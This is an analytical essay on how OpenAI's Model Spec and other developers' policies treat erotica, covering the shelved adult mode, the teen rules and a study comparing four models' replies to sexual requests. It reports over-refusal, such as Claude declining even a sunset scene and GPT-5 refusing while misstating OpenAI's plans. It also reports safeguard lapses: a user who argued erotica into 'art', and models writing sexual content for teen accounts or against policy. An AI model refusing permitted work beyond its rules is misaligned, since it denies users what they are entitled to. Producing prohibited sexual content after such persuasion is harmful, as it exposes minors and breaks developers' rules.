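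John Stuart Mill argued that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to restrict an adult's freedom. OpenAI also kept the option of refusing adults for their own good, which became important once its advisers began to worry about users becoming attached to chatbots.

The revised text sorted disallowed content into three groups:

| Group | What it covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | None |
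| Restricted | Dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data, for example | The model could edit or translate text that the user supplied |
| Sensitive | Erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, extreme gore | The same, plus scientific, historical, news, creative and other suitable contexts |

Only sexual content involving minors remained forbidden in every context, even if the user had supplied the text. But in a new comment, OpenAI promised to keep "drawing a hard line against potentially harmful uses like sexual deepfakes and revenge porn". Both harm a real person who has not consented, so the new text was closer to a harm principle than the old test of what was appropriate in a professional setting.

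### Whether the 2025 text allowed erotica

A story is creative by almost any definition. If every story counts as a creative context, the exception allows the model to write erotica for anyone who asks for it as fiction, which leaves the rule with little effect.

OpenAI's own example, however, supports a stricter reading. A user asks for a steamy story, and the Spec marks a reply as compliant if it continues the story without becoming explicit, and as a violation if it describes the sex explicitly. The comment on "grown-up mode" also supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote that it was still "exploring how to let developers and users generate erotica", which suggests that it did not yet permit this.

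The passages fit together best if explicit writing is acceptable only when the work has some purpose besides arousal, and a bare request for a steamy story doesn't show one. On that reading, the model should treat these requests differently:

- A translator pastes in an explicit passage from a published novel. The model can translate it.
- A student asks about erotic books in eighteenth-century Paris. The historical context allows a frank answer.
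- A reader asks for a steamy story. The model can write the romance but should leave out the explicit details.
- A novelist asks for an explicit scene that her plot needs. The exception seems to allow it, but the example gives her reason to expect a tamer version.

The novelist's case is the hard one because the model can't check whether she has a manuscript, and a reader who wants erotica can easily claim to have one.

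Journalists interpreted the text differently. Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, had the boldest headline, but the article more carefully described a universal policy that "potentially gives ChatGPT users more flexibility". The Verge's article treated permission for erotica as something OpenAI was still exploring. Fortune (2025) later wrote that the guidelines had permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. That is a fair summary of the rule, but it omits how OpenAI had marked the steamy story.

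### How the models behaved

Users found that ChatGPT handled erotica inconsistently. In early 2025, one user described getting explicit stories by arguing that merely titillating writing could be art. In April, ChatGPT produced sexual content for TechCrunch's test accounts with teenage ages after only a few messages.

By the autumn, other users were complaining of the opposite. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one person had asked GPT-5 about the adult content that Altman had promised that October, and got the answer that ChatGPT would never allow explicit content again. A chatbot usually has no information about its developer's plans, so the answer was poor evidence of what OpenAI would do. But it does show that the policy did little to help a user who wanted to know what to expect.

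OpenAI says a model may not match the Spec because training can lag behind a new version or teach the model something unintended. Training also can't cover every situation, so the model may generalise in the wrong way. The company says it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, so a simple lag is unlikely to explain the refusals that users still encountered eight months after the February revision.

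Altman suggested another explanation that October, writing that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health. This may well explain some of the refusals. But OpenAI had intended the February text to cover every reason for its models to refuse, and users could not have learned from it that mental health was a reason to refuse a love scene.

OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly to help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. The Spec did this badly for erotica. If the model refused to write the novelist's scene, she couldn't tell whether it was over-refusing or behaving as intended. OpenAI has published scores for how well its models follow each section of the Spec, but those can't show which it was either, because each score combines many subjects.

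### The usage policies of October 2025

Until late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies told developers not to build tools that might be inappropriate for minors. These included tools for sexually explicit or suggestive content, unless the purpose was scientific or educational. The rule barred a company from running an erotic story service for adults on OpenAI's models, even if the company checked every customer's age.

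On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced these rules with a single set for all its products. The new policies forbid sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, CSAM, the grooming of minors, sexual roleplay involving minors, and exposing minors to sexual content. They contain no general ban on erotica for adults.

Each of these prohibitions protects a child or someone who has not consented, so the policies leave adults about as free on erotica as Mill would have. The Spec, which determines what the model is supposed to write, is stricter. An adult who asked ChatGPT for an explicit story in November 2025 probably didn't violate the policies, but the Spec still prohibited the model from writing it.

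He could not remove that rule by stating his age and giving consent. OpenAI lets users change defaults, such as tone, but neither users nor developers can override its hard rules, which included the limits on erotica. A request could fall within the exception because of its context, but only OpenAI could lift the rule itself, as it planned to do for verified adults.

### Revisions about distress and attachment

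OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two other updates to the Spec in the autumn of 2025. On 12 September OpenAI changed its guidance on refusals to favour "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. The tame version of the steamy story is an example, because the model writes a romance instead of lecturing the user.

On 27 October OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section, "Respect real-world ties". The new section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, including when they think of it as a companion. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so users can't switch it off.

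The new section affects interactive erotica more than stories. A finished story about two invented lovers doesn't obviously conflict with it. But the section does discourage a character who tells the user every night that she needs only him and that he should need only her, even if their conversations are never explicit. OpenAI could therefore permit erotica and still forbid the kind of devoted partner some companion apps sell. There is no evidence in the research on compulsive use that banning only the explicit scenes would have the same effect.

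### The Under-18 Principles

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and support, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

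For sexual content, the main change was to roleplay. In October OpenAI had described the protected version of ChatGPT as "reducing" sexual, romantic and violent roleplay. Under the December text, the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the ban also covers first-person romantic roleplay and applies even if the prompt is fictional, historical or educational.

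Contexts of this kind can make explicit content acceptable for adults, but they make no difference to roleplay for teenagers. As a result, the model doesn't have to judge whether a 15-year-old who asks for a vampire romance really needs it for a drama class, though it will sometimes refuse one who does.

The principles are meant to protect minors and cover romance even without sex, so they also respond to worries about attachment. OpenAI added more guidance on how the model should relate to teenagers on 18 August 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Like the adult rules, the text describes what OpenAI intends, but Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the promised guardrails did not work.

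### The promise of an adult mode

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, under its principle of treating "adult users like adults". The company never launched the feature. The grounds it gave in public differ from those that the press obtained from other sources:

| Date | Event | Ground OpenAI gave in public | Grounds reported from other sources |
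|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman promises erotica for December | Autonomy | None |
| December 2025 | OpenAI moves the launch to early 2026 | Minors, because age prediction needed more work | None |
| January 2026 | Advisers object at a meeting | None | Attachment and minors |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI delays the launch again | Business focus | Internal concerns and technical problems |
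| Late March 2026 | OpenAI puts the feature on hold indefinitely | Business focus | Reputation, because investors were worried |

Altman's argument for the feature resembled Mill's. After a day of criticism, he wrote that erotica had been only one example of the freedom he meant to give adults, and that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan with age ratings for films. The company would still forbid things that harm other people, and it would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently. This last exception also fits Mill's theory, because he limited his principle to people in the maturity of their faculties.

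The announcement also relied on Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated enough of ChatGPT's "serious mental health issues" to relax its restrictions, according to a news report quoted in Instapundit's *UM, THAT’S NICE?* Altman's post gave no figures. OpenAI released new guidance on delusions and emotional reliance 13 days later, so it had evidently not finished working on the problem.

OpenAI told Fortune that the plan built on the latest Model Spec and kept the limits on harmful uses such as deepfakes. This understates the change, because the February text allowed erotica only in suitable contexts, whereas Altman's plan would have required only that the user be an adult.

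The December date passed without a launch. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* attributes the new date of early 2026 to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products as CEO of Applications.

### The advisers' warning

In October 2025, the month of Altman's announcement, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise on what healthy interaction with AI should look like for people of all ages. Its members came from fields such as psychology and cognitive neuroscience. According to the Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI told the council at a meeting in January 2026 that it was going ahead with erotica despite the reservations members had already expressed.

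According to people familiar with the meeting, the members were unanimous and furious. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

The phrase made headlines, but it is one person's remark, relayed by people the newspaper does not name. It also combines two claims. The first, that some people in crisis become dangerously attached to a chatbot, is a serious concern whether or not the chatbot writes erotica. The second, that erotica would make the attachment stronger, is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it. The council's warning about minors had firmer support, because OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors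 as adults.

The Journal also reviewed internal documents, which are better evidence than recollections of a meeting. In them, OpenAI staff identified four risks:

- compulsive use;
- emotional overreliance on the chatbot;
- a drive towards more extreme or taboo content;
- the crowding out of offline social and romantic relationships.

The first two would mainly harm the user. A drive towards extreme content might affect other people if it changed how he treated them or led him to ask for forbidden material. Only the crowding out of relationships directly involves someone else, such as a partner who sees less of him. Most of the documented worry was therefore about harm to the users themselves, whom Altman wanted to treat as adults, and Mill would have responded with advice and warnings.

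In response to some of these points, OpenAI's spokeswoman described the planned content as smut rather than pornography, limited to text with no erotic images, voice or video. She said that OpenAI trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need relationships in the real world. The company also planned to monitor the feature's long-term effects, good and bad. This would have produced evidence that nobody has yet, but the first users would have borne the risk while OpenAI collected it.

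### The halt in March 2026

In early March OpenAI said it was delaying adult mode to work on other products but still intended to release it. The Journal's unnamed sources also cited internal concerns and technical challenges.

Later that month, OpenAI delayed adult mode indefinitely. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that the company confirmed the hold and again attributed it to a change of focus, toward business customers and away from what it called "side quests". Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had closed its video app Sora, ending a billion-dollar partnership with Disney. It may well have dropped adult mode for the same reason, without changing its mind about erotica.

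The public explanation and the reported ones are compatible. A company that is narrowing its work has good reason to cut a feature that engineers find hard to build and advisers oppose. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides, so a feature that its advisers had linked to suicide carried an unusual legal risk. AFP reported that OpenAI wanted to study the long-term effects of explicit conversations before deciding, which suggests that concern about users' attachment to the chatbot was also a factor.

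Investors were also worried, which Thubron connects with the Grok scandal. The comparison is understandable but unfair to OpenAI's plan, because Grok's victims were real people shown in images, and OpenAI had excluded images from adult mode. A company can still lose its reputation over a text-only feature if the public doesn't make that distinction.

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode within the company, and OpenAI later fired her. The company says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her opposition. Public information does not establish which account is right.

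Neither public explanation in March was that an adult's private reading harms other people. OpenAI did not withdraw the principle Altman had announced or claim to have found evidence against it.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, still described adult mode as an idea OpenAI was studying. The mode had no launch date, and requests to ChatGPT for erotica were still subject to the existing restrictions.

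OpenAI published another version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

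For erotica, two of these values could conflict. Human agency favors writing the story an adult asks for, but care is a reason to hesitate if he has been requesting such stories for six hours a night. A model that could tell these situations apart would improve on a fixed rule, though it would have to take his habits into account as well as his request, and some adults would find that more intrusive than a refusal.

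The release note, copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to some default behaviours but none to the rule on erotica. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The 2025 example of the steamy story addressed a difficult case, but its answer was hard to reconcile with the rule.

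OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's model release notes up to 24 November 2026 list new models and a classifier for detecting CSAM, but no adult mode.

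## How other developers draw the line

OpenAI has struggled to say when a sexual story counts as creative writing. Most other developers avoid that problem, either by banning sexual content more broadly or by permitting it as long as no real person appears in it. Nearly all of them forbid a nude picture of a colleague, but they disagree about whether to allow a sexual story about two fictional adults.

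Anthropic has the broadest ban. Its *Usage Policy* forbids people to depict or request sex acts, generate content about sexual fetishes or fantasies, or "engage in erotic chats". The current version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The ban has no stated exception for fiction, so a novelist whose plot needs an explicit scene is more restricted than under OpenAI's Model Spec.

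Google's rule depends on what the content is for. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans sexually explicit content, for example content created for pornography or sexual gratification, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. The earlier policy gave "sexual chatbots" as an example and excluded artistic work from the ban. Google said its December 2024 rewrite didn't add policies or change enforcement. But a novelist who could have argued under the earlier policy that the ban didn't apply to her now needs Google to grant an exception.

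xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. In its policy of 14 August 2026, SpaceXSI (2026) has no general ban on sexual content about adults. It forbids users to undress real people in pictures, put them in a sexual context or sexualise children. The company also sells sexual content as a feature, through companions such as Ani and the "Spicy" mode that NDTV's *Microsoft AI Chief Says Won't Build Chatbots For "Simulated Erotica* mentions.

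The French developer Mistral AI also does not prohibit adult erotica. Its *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits intimate images of anyone without the explicit consent of everybody involved. A couple who both consent could therefore make an intimate picture of themselves together, which would concern only them.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs a model that anyone can download, mainly prohibits crimes and violations of other people's rights, and doesn't ban lawful erotica. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no rules about content.

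The companion app Character.AI bans pornographic content, and in November 2025 it stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended chats. Microsoft's position comes from remarks by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, reported in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming* (Rogelberg, 2025).

| Developer and date | Erotic text | Explicit images | Real people | Age check | Can a business customer change the rule? | Reason the company gives |
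|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceXSI), August 2026 | Not banned | Not banned | No undressing or sexual depiction | None in this policy | No | Users' control over the service |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Banned | Banned | No non-consensual intimate imagery | Claude.ai is for over-18s | No | Preventing real-world harm |
| Google, December 2024 | Banned if made to arouse | Banned if made to arouse | No non-consensual intimate imagery | None in this policy | No exception for businesses | Responsible, legal and safe use |
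| Meta (Llama 4), April 2025 | Not banned if lawful | The model writes only text | No impersonation without consent | Where the law requires one | Yes, within the licence | Safe and fair use |
| Microsoft (remarks), October 2025 | Not offered | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Erotic avatars are dangerous |
| Mistral AI, November 2025 | Not banned | Not banned | Everyone shown must consent | None in this policy | Yes, on its own servers | Neutral technology and users' choice |
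| Character.AI, November 2025 | Pornographic content banned | Pornographic content banned | Same ban applies | No open-ended chat for under-18s | No, it is a consumer app | Teenagers' safety, for the age rule |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | No rule | The model writes only text | No rule beyond the law | None | Yes | None |

### What a business customer can change

Many people use these models through another company's product, such as a writing app. That company may rent access to the model from the developer or run a copy on its own computers, and this largely determines whose rules apply.

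Anthropic's prohibitions cover everyone who uses its models, including its business customers' own customers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explain in *Claude's Constitution* that a business may change Claude's default behaviour only within the usage policies, for example by turning on violence for a fiction app. ConductAtlas' *Operator and User Softcoded Permission Hierarchy* quotes a document on Claude Sonnet 5 that lets businesses allow "adult-only content". This more likely means things like violence and swearing than erotica, which the usage policy prohibits. An erotic story service can't use Claude even if it verifies that every reader is an adult.

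Google lets developers loosen the software filter for sexual content in its Gemini models, but its policy on such content still applies. A developer who loosens the filter to run a sex-education service may be within the rules, while one who does so to sell erotica is not.

Mistral gives its business customers much more freedom. Its usage policy does not apply to its open-source models or to models running on a customer's or partner's servers, so a business that wants to offer erotica can set its own rules in these cases. The policy's ban on non-consensual intimate imagery doesn't apply either, so only the law and whatever rules the business adopts protect the people depicted.

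*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes two ways to make such rules binding. A developer can put them in the terms of service for a product it runs, or in the copyright licence for a model that others download. Meta uses a licence for Llama, so its rules still bind businesses that run the model themselves, but they are hard to enforce because Meta doesn't see what the model produces on other people's computers. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but this helps only if someone notices a violation and reports it.

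One clear advantage of leaving the choice to the business is that a dedicated erotica service can check its readers' ages without making hundreds of millions of other people prove theirs. This approach works badly if the business is careless, and a developer that has given up control over its model can do little about it.

### Microsoft's refusal and the case for permission

Suleyman ruled out offering "simulated erotica" at a conference in California on 23 October 2025, nine days after Sam Altman had promised erotica to verified adults. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he said. "Other companies will build that." He called the turn towards "sexbot" avatars "very dangerous" and thought companies should consciously avoid such things.

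His reason had more to do with AI imitating people than with sex. According to Rogelberg, he had already warned that AI systems that mimic human language and behaviour are harder to regulate and may serve people less well. He made the same point in an earlier blog post, quoted by the American broadcaster KRDO: "We must build AI for people; not to be a digital person".

This objection is reasonable for a character who plays the user's lover every night, but much weaker for a finished story about two other people, since the reader has no more reason to treat the system as a person than if he had asked for a detective story. The objection also applies to companions that never mention sex. On the day of Suleyman's remarks, Microsoft announced that its assistant Copilot could refer to earlier chats and use an optional sassy tone. Neither feature is erotic, but memory and personality can both encourage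 attachment, as the reactions of Replika's users in 2023 suggest.

Altman had defended allowing explicit content on the grounds of adults' autonomy, and he wrote that giving people "a lot of freedom" in how they use AI is an important part of OpenAI's mission. He and Suleyman could agree about most of the facts and still disagree about whether to allow it, because Suleyman was willing to withhold a service for the user's own good.

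The investor Mark Cuban objected on commercial grounds, predicting that Altman's plan would "backfire" because parents would not trust the age checks and would push their children towards other chatbots. Parents might distrust even checks that worked well, since they can't easily test them. Refusal can also be a selling point. Copilot had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and KRDO describes Microsoft as betting that its approach would win a wider audience. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it stood to gain indirectly from a feature that it refused to build.

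### Whether models follow the rules

A written ban doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in April and May 2025. Each model was given 20 romantic or sexual requests, many of which asked it to play the user's girlfriend. There were five requests at each of four levels, from watching a sunset together to graphic sex. Lai scored each reply from 0, a complete refusal, to 4, a direct or strongly implied description of sexual activity.

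Claude refused all 20 requests, including the one about a sunset. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, which doesn't cover the sunset request, so Claude was stricter than the rule. GPT-4o went along with romantic requests and steered more explicit ones back towards romance. Gemini also wrote romantic scenes, but gave mixed responses at the third level and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek was inconsistent, and sometimes promised to stay respectful and then described intimate touching.

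Lai's scores for two of the requests show how far apart the models were:

| Model | A mildly suggestive request | A more explicit request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 1 |

Gemini and DeepSeek gave the more sexual reply to the milder request. This could happen if their safeguards reacted more to explicit words in the request than to the model's reply. If so, a user who asked politely could have received something that Google's policy prohibits, while one who asked bluntly would have got a refusal. But these are only two of 20 requests, and there may be other explanations.

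The study has other weaknesses. Lai quotes two different DeepSeek replies to the same request, one a flat refusal and the other a refusal that turns into a seduction scene, and doesn't explain whether the model received the request twice. If models vary that much from one attempt to the next, a single score is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Girlfriend roleplay is also a poor guide to how the models would have treated the novelist. All four models are now old, so the results are best taken as a record of how widely four large developers differed in early 2025.

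More recent evidence about Grok concerns real people and children, where xAI's rules are strictest. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against xAI's policy. The rule for adults at the time was narrower than the public reaction might suggest. It prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and someone could argue that a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't pornographic. The August 2026 text closes most of this gap, because it also covers undressing people and placing them in an "intimate or sexual context".

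The clearer rule also has to be enforced. After an NBC report in April 2026, X's safety team said that X prohibited explicit deepfakes made without consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later report that found such images and videos on Grok's website. They disappeared shortly after journalists asked about them, which suggests the company could have removed them sooner.

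Meta's internal guidance for its chatbots was looser than its public policy. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the guidance had allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a spokesman called the examples erroneous, said the company had removed them and pointed to policies that prohibit sexualised roleplay between adults and minors.

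### Whether the rules follow evidence or pressure

If developers had based their rules on the evidence about harm to other people, they would be strictest about real people and children. They would treat violent erotica more cautiously than affectionate erotica, and images more cautiously than text. They would be most relaxed about private stories of invented adults, provided the readers really were adults.

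The rules on real people fit the evidence well. Nearly every developer in the comparison protects them in some way, and the harm to someone whose fake nude picture circulates is clear. The rules on text and images fit less well, because Anthropic and Google ban both and xAI and Mistral ban neither, although an image model trained on both pornography and pictures of children poses a risk that a story does not. OpenAI's abandoned adult mode was closer to the evidence because it would have allowed only text.

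Few of the rules treat violent erotica differently from other erotica. Mistral's partly do, because they forbid content that glorifies violence but not erotica in general. Anthropic specifically forbids glorifying sexual violence, but its general ban on erotica would already exclude a violent erotic story.

Concern about minors doesn't explain the differences either. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be over 18 and began enforcing this more actively in April 2026, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Enforces Age Policy, Locking Out Under-18 Users* (2026). Anthropic still bans erotica, whereas xAI and Mistral permit it under usage policies that contain no age rule. If protecting children were the main consideration, Anthropic would have the least reason of the three to ban it.

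Anthropic doesn't say that a broad ban makes other rules easier to enforce, though that could still justify one. Its policy aims in general to prevent "real-world harm" but doesn't explain what harm an erotic story does. The company also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A ban on their private reading is hard to reconcile with that unless something else outweighs it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's guidelines may reflect "commercial viability, legal constraints, or reputational factors". They don't mention erotica there, but such factors would explain the ban better than the published evidence on harm does.

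Companies that sell apps have commercial reasons to limit sexual content. Apple's App Store rules prohibit overtly sexual or pornographic material, including written descriptions meant to arouse. Payment companies can be stricter than the law. In August 2021 OnlyFans announced that it would ban explicit content, and its founder, Tim Stokely, blamed the banks. The company reversed the decision within a week, after performers who earned their living on the site protested.

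Pressure from payment companies sometimes protects people. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor, which would not serve a platform with explicit AI-generated images. The same month, Civitai banned depictions of real people. It said the ban was a condition for talks with new payment partners, and it also cited new laws. The ban helped the women whose faces users had been copying, whatever the payment companies' motives. But the original processor had objected to all explicit AI images, including those of people who don't exist.

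Apple and Google apply this pressure unevenly, and they were lenient towards Grok. A small company that writes lawful erotica may therefore face a stricter rule in practice than a large one whose product has publicly generated undressed images of real people.

Developers also have commercial reasons to allow sexual content. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune that OpenAI had seen signs of demand for erotic content and had to balance that market against its promise to benefit humanity. xAI offers its companions to paying subscribers, so it profits if people want to keep talking to them. Its policy does not mention emotional dependence, even though that is the risk most closely tied to the product.
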